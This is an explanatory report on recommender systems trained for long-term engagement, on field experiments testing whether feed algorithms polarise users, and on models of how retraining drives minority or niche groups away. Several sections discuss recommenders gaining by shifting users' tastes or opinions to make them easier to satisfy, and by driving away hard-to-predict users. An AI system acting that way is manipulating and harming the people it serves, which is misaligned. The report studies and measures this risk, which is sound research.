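Several large platforms now train recommenders on long-run outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live YouTube experiment in which Google tested a system that maximised total engagement over a limited number of days. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a reinforcement learning system that ranks videos by their expected effect on long-term satisfaction. YouTube has fully launched it, first on the page where people watch videos and later on the home page and in Shorts. The first version raised YouTube's main satisfaction measure by 0.21 per cent, and a better model of how people scan a list added 0.66 per cent. According to Wu and colleagues, most other deployed systems still combined short-term predictions with a hand-designed formula.

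*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a test in late 2024 on a fifth of the users of Kuaishou's short-video feed. Reinforcement learning raised average watch time by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent. *SaFRO* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to Kuaishou's video search. It reports live tests, as well as offline tests in which a simulator predicted whether users would return the next day.

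Pinterest trains its recommender systems on signs that a user will come back. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain that retention is hard to train on because returns are rare, come late and are hard to credit to any one recommendation. They instead reward a recommendation for what the user does later in the session, such as saving or downloading images. They chose these signals by looking for behaviour that came before a lasting rise in use, from at most one active day a week to at least three. Pinterest uses these rewards in its home feed, search, related images and notifications. The rewards also work with ordinary supervised models, so a platform can train for later behaviour without reinforcement learning.

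Another Pinterest system, described in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), learns to predict whether people will return to the images they save. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, it raised clicks on these return visits by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent.

Spotify's podcast recommender is the closest deployed example of a system that gains by changing its users. It scores a new podcast by multiplying the chance that a listener tries it by one plus the number of days the listener is then likely to return to it over the next two months (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023, *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*). A podcast with a 10 per cent chance of a first listen and two expected return days scores 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. One with a 5 per cent chance and nine return days scores 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the system recommends it even though the listener is less likely to try it. In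 one live test, this method increased listening due to the recommendations by 81 per cent over 60 days among the users affected.

Here the system gives up immediate listening to create a habit, but the listener may be glad of the habit, and nothing suggests that it polarises anyone. Spotify's model also assumes that recommending one podcast does not affect future listening to another. It therefore could not learn the strategy of Evans and Kasirzadeh's agent, which relied on right-wing posts making left-wing ones more appealing.

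None of these publications shows or tests whether a deployed system shifts people's tastes or opinions to make them easier to satisfy. They measure clicks, listening and return visits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the paper on an earlier YouTube policy plots five days of test results and doesn't compare early and late versions of the policy. By Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition, proving that a system exploits tampering requires showing that the same training would have produced a different policy if recommendations didn't affect tastes, and outsiders can't run that comparison.

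### How far ahead the systems plan

A common reply to these worries is that commercial systems plan over horizons too short to benefit from tampering. Maystre and colleagues report that companies almost always train recommenders on short-term measures. Earlier work on reinforcement learning either covered a single viewing session, as Ben Ayed and colleagues also do, or used discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9 per recommendation.

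In Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, discounting this steep would remove the incentive. Showing the strong left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks immediately and raises the expected clicks on each later left-wing post by only 0.022 on average. Even if the recommendations went on forever, the later gains would outweigh the loss only with a discount factor above about 0.93.

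Real data is also much noisier than simulated data. Maystre and colleagues compare measuring how one recommendation affects months of listening to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. In their illustrative experiments, a method with built-in assumptions about listening habits needed up to 120,000 times less data than a generic one. A subtle strategy with many steps would therefore be hard for a generic algorithm to find in real logs.

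This is a good reason to doubt that today's systems have learned elaborate manipulation, but a weaker one where tastes change quickly. In the conspiracy video example, a discount factor of 0.4 is enough for the system to gain by changing its users. Horizons are also getting longer, and Spotify's is 60 days.

### When selection brings the incentive back

Short-sighted training can also fail to keep a system short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve performance but the learner would not learn it. They tested this with an agent that repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns half a point more now but loses a full point in the next round. An agent with a discount factor of zero should therefore defect, and simple learners did.

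Adding population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, changed the result. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Those that had cooperated in the previous round had higher scores at selection, so they were copied.

Q-learning with a discount factor of zero also failed in three of five runs, even with no selection between agents. When a learner usually repeats its last choice, its cooperative choices mostly follow earlier cooperative ones. It then attributes to the current choice a reward that the previous choice earned.

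Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. They assumed that showing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, and that users visit more often when the top article interests them more. The recommender's score was its accuracy in predicting clicks. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also made interests drift faster and further and changed the mix of users sooner. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the extra drift appeared only in those that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. After a few hundred steps, there was typically only one type of user left.

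The proposed remedy was to move the agents between copies of the environment, so that no agent received the later benefits of its own choices. This worked well in the simple tests but failed on the news site.

Companies also select among versions of their recommenders. According to Wu and colleagues, YouTube sets some of its reward weights through live experiments. Pinterest's test of return visits lasted two months. Such selection could favour a version that changes its users, even if each version optimises only for the next step. The effect is probably much weaker than in Krueger and colleagues' tests, where the problem grew with the number of agents and the frequency of selection.

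The news site can also gain by losing users, because its accuracy rises when people who are hard to predict leave. Whether this improves its score depends on whether the score is an average or a total. In the earlier example of 900 well-served and 100 badly served users, losing the smaller group raises the average hit rate but cuts total hits per round from 560 to 540. Selecting for average accuracy therefore favours a version that drives the group away, while selecting for total engagement favours one that keeps it.

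## What experiments on live platforms have measured

Simulations can show only what follows from assumptions about how people respond to recommendations. To measure the actual response, researchers change the feeds of a randomly chosen group of users and compare that group with users whose feeds stay the same. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so any difference too large to be chance is an effect of the new feed.

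Most of the large experiments concern American politics and affective polarisation. They usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards a party's supporters from 0 to 100. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about tastes in films or music. The evidence on those tastes comes from small laboratory studies.

### Ways to change a feed

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on a set of experiments during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform. For three months, some of them saw the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. Related experiments demoted posts from sources that shared the user's politics, cut back reshared posts or removed political advertisements.

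Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment on X without the company's help. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure both the effect of switching the algorithm on and the effect of switching it off.

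A browser extension allows finer changes. It intercepts the posts a platform sends to the user's computer, and a server rearranges them before they appear. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party and support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for one group of users and added flagged posts that agreed with the user's own politics for another. Each group had its own control group. The changes followed three days of normal feeds and lasted seven days, and 1,256 people completed the study.

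Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X together for 9,386 people between September 2024 and February 2025. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives:

- One moved posts and comments up if a classifier rated them as constructive, for example because they showed compassion or reasoning.
- Another did the same but also moved insults and moral outrage down.
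- A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that contradict stereotypes about the two parties.
- The last added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

Of the 16,823 people who installed the extension and completed the first survey, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the last survey. The early losses do not bias the comparison between rankings, because everyone saw a normal feed for at least the first two weeks. Later, people dropped out at similar rates under all the rankings. The last survey took place in January, so the results on attitudes reflect three to four months of changed feeds, not six.

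*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on an imitation of YouTube. The researchers manipulated the recommendations to create filter bubbles and "rabbit holes", in which each video leads to a more extreme one. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering questions about their views, according to Penn's Computational Social Science Lab in *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

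### What people see

Ranking algorithms change what people see, but not in the same way on every platform. Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that each of several hundred participants would see under X's chronological and algorithmic settings. Posts from news organisations made up 27 per cent of the chronological feed but only 11 per cent of the algorithmic one, while posts from political activists rose from about 22 to 27 per cent. Political posts were slightly more common overall in the algorithmic feed, where the share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher and that of liberal posts 1.0 point higher.

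Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources than the algorithmic feeds, though on Facebook the chronological feed contained less uncivil language. Turning off the algorithm therefore changes the feed differently on each platform, and it can combine changes that push people's attitudes in opposite directions.

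*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with chronological order and asked users about the tweets. The engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected. Milli and colleagues also examined a ranking based on what users said they wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it might reinforce echo chambers if people avoided hostile posts by asking for less from their opponents altogether.

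These findings concern which tweets are selected and how people immediately react to them. They do not show whether seeing such tweets for months changes anyone's views.

### How long people stay

Platforms earn most of their money from advertising (ProMarket, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025), so they have a reason to show whatever keeps people on the site. In experiments, their rankings have kept people more engaged. Guess and colleagues report that people spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram when their feeds were chronological. On X, switching the algorithm on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25). A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another, and the interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. Switching the algorithm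 off lowered the index by about 0.06 standard deviations, but the interval just includes zero.

Less divisive rankings do not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. Stray and colleagues found that their five alternative rankings, on average, reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes, or about 19 seconds, on X. The ranking designed to appeal to both parties was an exception and reduced time on X. The average increase suggests that X's existing ranking did not maximise time on the site, but the extension recorded only desktop use, so some of the extra time may have replaced time on the phone. In their shorter study, Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on time spent, posting, likes or reposts, though a study of that size could easily miss a small effect.

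Stray and colleagues also asked people whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection or seen something harmful in the past two weeks. An index of experience based on the answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, even though people spent more time on the platforms. The decline came mainly from the ranking that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. These may have upset people or, in the second case, displaced posts they valued. Researchers also cannot tell from average minutes whether a particular group, such as people with niche tastes, is giving up on a platform.

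### What people believe

Gauthier and colleagues found the clearest effect on political opinions. People who switched to X's algorithmic feed became more conservative on an index of attitudes to policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations (interval 0.04 to 0.21). This shift would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively.

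The effect appeared to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample is too small to establish this difference reliably, but if it is real, the algorithm moved the views of the parties' supporters further apart, which is one part of polarisation. It did not significantly change how people felt about each other.

Switching the algorithm off did not produce the opposite effect. The same index moved by only 0.017 standard deviations, still in the conservative direction. This estimate is fairly precise because it comes from three times as many people. The effect probably persists because the algorithm leads some people to follow conservative accounts, whose posts remain in their feeds after it is off. Of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7 per cent followed conservative accounts afterwards, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who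 stayed on the chronological one.

The researchers checked this with the participants who let them record their feeds at the end of the experiment. In a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithmic feed than for people who had never switched. The difference is large, but it comes from a small subsample, and the interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

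Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently from the other group to the same posts. They were older and better educated, and used X more for news. Reweighting the data for these characteristics left the results much the same, but the two groups may also differ in unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

The experiments on other platforms found no comparable change in opinions. The chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Liu and colleagues found that more partisan video recommendations had no detectable polarising effect in the short term.

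### How people feel about their opponents

Piccardi and colleagues found that people whose feeds contained fewer hostile partisan posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party a day after the experiment. The interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. People who saw more such posts felt 2.5 degrees colder (interval 0.2 to 4.8). Chance is a less likely explanation because the two changes had opposite effects.

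The two effects are similar in size, even though the first group saw 91 per cent fewer flagged posts than its control group and the second saw only 23 per cent more. Adding hostile posts may therefore have a stronger effect than removing the same number, but the added posts also differed from the removed ones in that they all agreed with the user's politics.

In surveys inside the feed, anger and sadness also rose and fell with exposure to these posts, by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. The survey after the experiment did not detect these effects.

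Stray and colleagues found a much smaller effect on their overall index of affective polarisation, which also covers how comfortable people are with having friends from each party. Across all five rankings, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 49th percentile. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees. Part of this came from people cooling towards their own party, so they warmed to the other party by less than 1.5 degrees. The researchers describe the 1.5-degree change as similar to the 2.1 degrees found on X, but the X study measured only feelings about the other party.

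The result is statistically significant, but not by a wide margin. The study had ten primary outcomes, and even if the new rankings had affected none of them, ten independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. All five rankings shifted the index in the same direction, which supports the result, but less strongly than five separate experiments would, because all five share one control group. Only two rankings had significant effects on their own: the one that added news, and the one that both promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones. The study found no significant effect on empathy with opponents or support for partisan violence.

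| Experiment | Platform and year | Change to the feed | Length of exposure | Effect on feelings about opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological order | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Fewer hostile partisan posts | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer |
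| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | More hostile partisan posts | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five less divisive rankings | 3–4 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The kind of change made to the feed explains the disagreement better than the platform or the length of exposure does. X produced both a null result and the largest effects, and those largest effects came from the shortest experiment. Switching between X's two feeds alters the amount of news, entertainment and activism at once, whereas the extension altered only the posts most likely to cause hostility. The timing and the choice of participants may also have mattered. The extension study ran at the height of a presidential campaign and recruited only people with a reasonable amount of politics in their feeds, while the study of X's own algorithm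 ran more than a year before the election.

The kind of content may also explain why exposure to the other side sometimes reduces polarisation and sometimes increases it. In Christopher Bail's experiment, following opposing political accounts on Twitter tended to harden people's views. Ro'ee Levy instead asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the opposing side, which reduced polarisation by about one degree.

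### Reported tastes in the laboratory

In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested whether recommendations affect how much people say they like something. They ran three laboratory experiments on anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to move towards a number they have just seen. Participants saw a rating that the system had supposedly predicted for them, then gave their own. In the first two experiments they rated a television programme immediately after watching it, and in the third they rated a joke. Their ratings moved towards the displayed prediction, roughly in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted it. The effect also depended on how reliable participants thought the system was.

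*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, a later paper by the same group, points out that the system then trains on these distorted ratings. Suppose someone would give a film three stars on their own, but seeing a prediction of four moves their rating a quarter of the way towards it, to 3.25. The system records an error of 0.75 when the true error is 1, so it seems more accurate than it is. If the person rated the film again after each retraining, the next prediction would be 3.25 and the next rating about 3.06, and the distortion would soon fade. But people seldom rate the same film twice, so the extra quarter of a star stays in the data and affects predictions for similar films.

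This is good evidence that recommendations can distort measurements of people's tastes, but not that they change those tastes. Someone who rates a comedy more highly just after seeing a high predicted rating may be no more likely to choose another comedy next month. Many feeds also don't show predicted ratings, so this kind of anchoring cannot occur there.

### Are the effects small, or are the trials too short?

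The null results may mean that ranking algorithms have little influence on polarisation. Garcia (2023), commenting on the Meta experiments in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concludes that they show the limits of changing news feeds to depolarise people. The experiments had large samples and ran for months, so they would probably have detected a large and rapid effect. Gauthier and colleagues also estimated the effect on affective polarisation precisely, and it was close to zero. Even rankings designed to reduce hostility, applied to three platforms for several months, had only a small effect. Family, television and events outside the platform also shape people's views while an experiment runs.

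The other reading is that short trials on separate individuals miss much of what an algorithm does. The results from X support this reading for trials that switch an algorithm off. Most participants in such trials have used the algorithm for years, so the control and treated groups share its past effects. If the algorithm has already influenced whom people follow, a few months without it will not undo that. Gauthier and colleagues note that in a 2018 experiment on Facebook, leaving the platform altogether, which also cuts people off from the accounts they follow, did reduce political polarisation.

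Short experiments can also miss slow changes. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a nearly indifferent user may barely change after one showing of an item but like it strongly after forty. An experiment that stopped after the first showing would find almost no effect. This objection is strong for an experiment with 23 minutes of videos and much weaker for one with three months of daily use. Stray and colleagues argue that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months, and that their results therefore show its lasting effect. Even if this is true of individual users, the argument does not cover changes over years in the people around them or in the content on offer. Researchers can use models to study longer periods, but the results then depend on the models' assumptions.

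Trials on individuals also miss effects that pass between users. The participants in the three-platform study were a tiny fraction of all users, so the study measured how a calmer feed affects someone when nearly everyone they interact with still has the usual one. Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because other experiments suggest that less polarised people share less polarising content. If treated and untreated users know each other, the benefit also spreads to the control group, so the measured difference understates it. Assigning everyone in a community to the same feed would capture more of these effects, but would require the platform's cooperation.

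Creators had no reason to adapt to these trials either. A politician who writes for millions of followers gains nothing by changing their posts to suit a few thousand participants. Stray and colleagues expect that creators would write more constructive posts if a platform rewarded them for all users, but creators might instead learn to satisfy the classifier without becoming any less divisive. In Lin and colleagues' simulations, rewarding varied recommendations pushed creators closer to polarisation, so it isn't safe to assume that creators' responses will help.

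Finally, the platforms' models did not retrain on a changed population. The extension could reorder only the posts each platform had already selected, usually the first 50 or so, using models trained almost entirely on people with ordinary feeds. If everyone had the new ranking, the models would learn from different reactions and select different posts. To measure this effect, a platform would have to maintain a separate model for each group of users and retrain it only on that group's data, long enough for the model and the group's behaviour to influence each other repeatedly.

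## How poor service drives a group off a platform

A platform can lose a group of users without treating them differently from anyone else. This can happen if one model serves everybody, training minimises the average error, and people who get poor service tend to leave. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) modelled these conditions in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. In one of their examples, a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with minority accents. Some speakers with those accents stop using it, so the next version learns from fewer of them and serves the rest even worse. Hashimoto and colleagues call this disparity amplification.

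### How an equal start becomes unequal

The model runs in rounds. In each round, every group has an average loss, a number that measures how badly the system serves its members. The expected size of group k in the next round is

λₖ × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here λₖ is the group's current size, Rₖ is its average loss, ν(Rₖ) is the share of users who stay at that loss, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. The platform then retrains on its current users, choosing the model with the lowest average loss across all of them. It does not know which group each user belongs to, and each group influences the model in proportion to its size.

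Suppose two groups have tastes at +1 and −1 on a scale, and the system has to offer everyone the same position on it. A user's loss is the squared distance between their taste and that position, and the share who stay is exp(−loss). Each group gets 50 newcomers per round. The position with the lowest average loss is the average taste of the current users. If the groups are the same size, that position is 0, everyone has a loss of 1, and 37 per cent of users stay. Each group then levels off at about 79 members, with 29 who stayed from the previous round and 50 newcomers.

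Now suppose that one group ends up with 84 members by chance and the other with 74. The average taste moves to 0.06, which lowers the larger group's loss to 0.88 and raises the smaller group's to 1.13. The larger group keeps 42 per cent of its members and the smaller one 32 per cent, so the gap between them grows from 10 people to 11. The table shows how the two groups change through repeated retraining.

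| Retrainings | Users at +1 | Users at −1 | Position offered | Retention at +1 | Retention at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 74 | 0.06 | 42% | 32% |
| 10 | 96 | 68 | 0.17 | 50% | 26% |
| 20 | 137 | 59 | 0.39 | 69% | 14% |
| 30 | 278 | 53 | 0.68 | 90% | 6% |

The losing group eventually shrinks to about 51 people, 50 of whom have only just arrived, so the group is excluded even though it never disappears. Meanwhile, the platform's overall figures improve over the 30 retrainings, with average loss falling from about 1 to 0.54 and total users rising from 158 to over 330.

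When the two groups are nearly equal in size, each retraining multiplies the gap between them by about 1.10. Both groups keep about 37 per cent of their members, so 37 per cent of any gap carries over to the next round. The larger group also receives better service, which adds another 74 per cent of the old gap. Newcomers arrive in equal numbers and don't change the gap, so it would close if these two effects added up to less than 100 per cent.

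Hashimoto and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If k groups start with equal sizes and equal losses, the balance between them is unstable when

ρ > k × (1 − ν) / |ν′|

ρ measures how strongly a small change in the mix of users shifts the groups' losses after retraining. On the right-hand side, 1 − ν is the share of users who leave each round, and |ν′| is how steeply retention falls as loss rises. In the example, the slopes of the two groups' losses at the shared position are 2 and −2. The sum of their squares is 8, and dividing it by the curvature of the average loss, which is 2, gives ρ = 4. This is larger than the right-hand side, which is 2 × 0.63 / 0.37, or about 3.4, so any difference between the groups will grow, however small it is. For more complicated models, ρ is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the same slopes and curvatures.

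The margin between 4 and 3.4 is narrow, and modest changes to the example reverse the result. If the tastes were at +1.2 and −1.2, a small gap would shrink by about 8 per cent per round, even though the groups would have less in common. Only 24 per cent of users would stay from one round to the next, so most of the population would be newcomers and little of any gap would carry over. Some variety of taste within each group also stabilises the balance, and a variance of 0.1 is enough. Disparity amplification therefore requires users who respond sharply to bad service but otherwise stay long enough for a gap to build up.

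Other ways of measuring loss make equality much more fragile. If the loss is distance rather than squared distance, the best shared position is the median taste. As soon as one group is larger by a single person, the median jumps to that group's taste. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that no retention function can make an equal start stable with this loss.

Amplification can also occur when a good compromise exists. In another of their simulations, a model sorts users into two classes. One dividing line works well for both groups, but the best line for either group alone is right only half the time for the other. Each group gets 1,000 newcomers per round, and the share who stay equals the model's accuracy for that group. Random fluctuations eventually favour one group, and retraining makes the model more accurate for that group and less accurate for the other. In most of the ten runs,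 accuracy for the losing group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) found a related pattern with several standard recommendation algorithms. The study simulated users responding to recommendations and systems learning from those responses. Over time, popular items crowded out others and the system's estimate of users' tastes shifted. These effects were generally stronger for users in the minority group. This supports the claim that retraining worsens the service, but not the claim that people leave as a result.

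To estimate how people respond to worse service, Hashimoto and colleagues collected feedback from 1,000 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each participant copied ten tweets using an autocomplete system and then said whether they would keep using it. Some copied tweets in African-American English and others in Standard American English, and the systems had been trained on different mixtures of the two. When the researchers put the answers into their model, the retention rate for African-American English was about 0.7 with ordinary training and 0.85 with a method that protects the worst-served users. The experiment shows that the quality of service affects what people say they would do, but the participants were copying other people's tweets for pay, so their answers are weak evidence about when real users leave.

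### Fairness rules that widen the gap

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) shows that when a platform tries to correct the imbalance by imposing a fairness rule every time it retrains, several common rules can make it grow. The paper uses the same equation for arrivals and departures, but its system makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and knows which group each person belongs to. The system approves everyone whose score is above their group's threshold, and it chooses the thresholds that minimise average error while obeying the rule.

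They examine three such rules. One requires the same threshold for both groups. Statistical parity requires the system to approve the same share of each group. Their version of equal opportunity requires the same false positive rate, meaning the system approves the same share of unqualified people in each group.

Statistical parity can make a service worse for one group. Suppose a music service decides who gets an alert about a new album. In group A, 60 per cent of users want the alert, compared with 20 per cent in group B. The service can tell exactly who they are, so without a fairness rule it would make no mistakes. Statistical parity requires it to alert the same share of each group. If A is larger, the service makes the fewest mistakes by alerting 60 per cent of both. Everyone in A then gets the right decision, while 40 per cent of B get an alert they don't want. The service has obeyed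 the rule, but only the members of B have a new reason to leave. If they do, A makes up an even larger share of the users, and the service has even less reason to choose a lower alert rate.

In this example, the rule creates the conflict. A system that can set a separate threshold for each group does not have to trade one group's errors against the other's, so a group's size does not affect the service it gets. All three rules link the two thresholds, which gives the larger group more influence over both.

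In Zhang and colleagues' model, the scores are imperfect, so the thresholds move gradually towards what suits the growing group. They prove that if the two groups have different retention rates in the first round, the difference grows in every later round. The proof assumes that when a group's share of the population grows, its retention rises and the other group's falls. All three rules meet this condition if people leave because of errors and the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. The proof also assumes that the groups' initial sizes are proportional to their numbers of newcomers and that both groups are growing, as on a new platform.

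In the long run, the groups' sizes are proportional to their numbers of newcomers divided by their departure rates. If equal numbers join but one group keeps 90 per cent of its members each round and the other keeps 80 per cent, the first group ends up twice as large. If the first group keeps 95 per cent instead, it ends up four times as large. In the simulations, one group sometimes dominated even though more newcomers joined the other.

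Decisions can also change the people who remain. For example, if the system makes more errors with qualified members of a group, they may leave faster than unqualified ones, which changes the group's mix of scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that the imbalance can then grow even faster, provided that the mix changes slowly compared with the groups' sizes.

A rule that equalises the groups' error rates avoids this spiral, because people then leave each group at the same rate. But this works only if people leave because of errors. If they leave because the system rejects them, for instance, two groups with the same error rate can still shrink at different speeds.

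*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch between fairness and retention in online dating. It reports that users of a large Japanese dating platform were more likely to leave the following month if they had few matches, and that the first few matches made the most difference. The researchers then simulated several ranking methods with data on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from the platform, using 60,000 other records to estimate how matches affect retention. A fairness method, designed to show people in proportion to their chances of matching, kept fewer users than one that maximised the number of matches. Matches were rare, and the fairness method used many recommendations on pairs who were unlikely to match.

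Maximising matches does not reliably keep users on a platform. In Kishimoto and colleagues' simulations with artificial data, where matches were more common, it produced far more matches than random ranking but kept almost the same share of users. The extra matches went largely to popular people who already had enough.

### A threshold for losing the niche group

In the models so far, newcomers keep every group from disappearing. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a fixed population in which a group can stop visiting altogether. Users belong to either a popular group or a niche group, and each group wants only its own kind of item. When someone visits, the recommender guesses their group from a list of numbers describing them, then recommends items for that group. A correct guess makes members of the visitor's group slightly more likely to visit in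 future, and a wrong guess makes them slightly less likely to.

On average, the visiting rate of the popular group changes at the speed

p × v × (2a − 1)

where p is the popular group's share of the population, v is its current visiting rate, and a is the recommender's accuracy for that group. The equation for the niche group is the same, with 1 − p in place of p. Visits from either group therefore rise when the recommender guesses right more than half the time, and fall when it guesses right less than half the time. Each visiting rate stays between 0 and 1.

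The recommender adapts faster than its users because it updates after every visit, while people tolerate some bad recommendations before they change their habits. Shashidhar and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which the recommender always reaches the best fit to the current mix of visitors before the visiting rates change. They can then replace the recommender with a formula and track only the two visiting rates.

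They prove that the two groups can't both disengage, because the recommender would have to do worse than a coin toss for both at once, which is impossible for a model that has found the best fit to their data. Three main outcomes remain: both groups stay, only the popular group stays, or only the niche group stays.

Which outcome occurs depends partly on how similar the groups look to the recommender. Let S be the similarity between the average features of the two groups and N the corresponding measure of the niche group's average with itself, both adjusted for how much the features vary. If S is negative for every possible mix of visitors, the groups are easy to tell apart and both stay. If S is positive, the niche group's visits fall when the popular group's share of the population is above the threshold

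p* = vₙN / (vₚS + vₙN)

where vₚ and vₙ are the visiting rates of the popular and niche groups.

For example, if S is half of N and both groups visit equally often, the threshold is two thirds. If 60 per cent of a platform's users belong to the popular group, the platform is below the threshold and the niche group keeps visiting. If the popular group later visits twice as often as the niche group, while S and N stay the same, the threshold falls to one half. The platform is now above it, although nobody has joined or left. The decline continues until the niche group has gone only if the threshold does not rise again, and Shashidhar and colleagues derive a separate condition for this.

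The threshold can also fall below the popular group's share of the population after both groups have started visiting more. In one simulation, each group makes up half of the population and has a visiting rate of 0.5. The threshold starts at 0.532, so visits from both groups rise. But the recommender serves the popular group better, and by the time that group's visiting rate reaches 0.601, the niche group's has reached only 0.506. The popular group now supplies 54 per cent of the visits, and the threshold has dropped to 0.49, just below the group's half share of the population. From then on, the niche group visits less and less until it stops completely. A platform that measured retention early would have found both groups becoming more active.

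This example also shows that the niche group does not have to be a minority. It loses because the other group is easier for the recommender to serve, and the difference in visits then adds to that group's advantage. In another simulation, the niche group disengaged when it made up half of the population but stayed when it made up three quarters.

In the model, a group's fate depends more completely on one shared rule than it would in practice. The recommender applies the same linear formula to everyone, using only visitor features that overlap between the groups. A system with a long record of what each person has watched could serve both groups well. The danger is greater for people the system has little data on, such as newcomers. The model also includes no rival services, so it can't show how much worse than the alternatives a service must be before people leave.

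### What the departure figures show

Shashidhar and colleagues also analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. They called users "niche-heavy" if at least 70 per cent of their interactions were with less popular items, and "popular-heavy" if at least 70 per cent were with popular ones. They counted a user as lost after 30 consecutive days without an interaction. The platform lost close to half of the niche-heavy users but only a quarter of the popular-heavy ones. The users who left had also tended to click on items lower in the recommended list, which suggests that the ranking suited them less well.

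The gap is large, but it does not prove that poor recommendations caused it. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows why with a simple model, in which the chance that a user leaves is (1 − q) × (1 − e), where q is the quality of the recommendations and e is everything else that keeps the person on the platform. If both groups get recommendations of quality 0.5, but e is 0 for niche listeners and 0.5 for the others, half of the niche listeners leave and a quarter of the others do. The result is the same if e is 0 for everyone and the quality is 0.5 for niche listeners and 0.75 for the others, so departure figures alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

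The value of e could plausibly differ between the groups. People with unusual tastes may do some of their listening on a specialist service or from a record collection. Under the 30-day rule, someone who listens only every couple of months also counts as lost, and one group may have more such listeners than the other.

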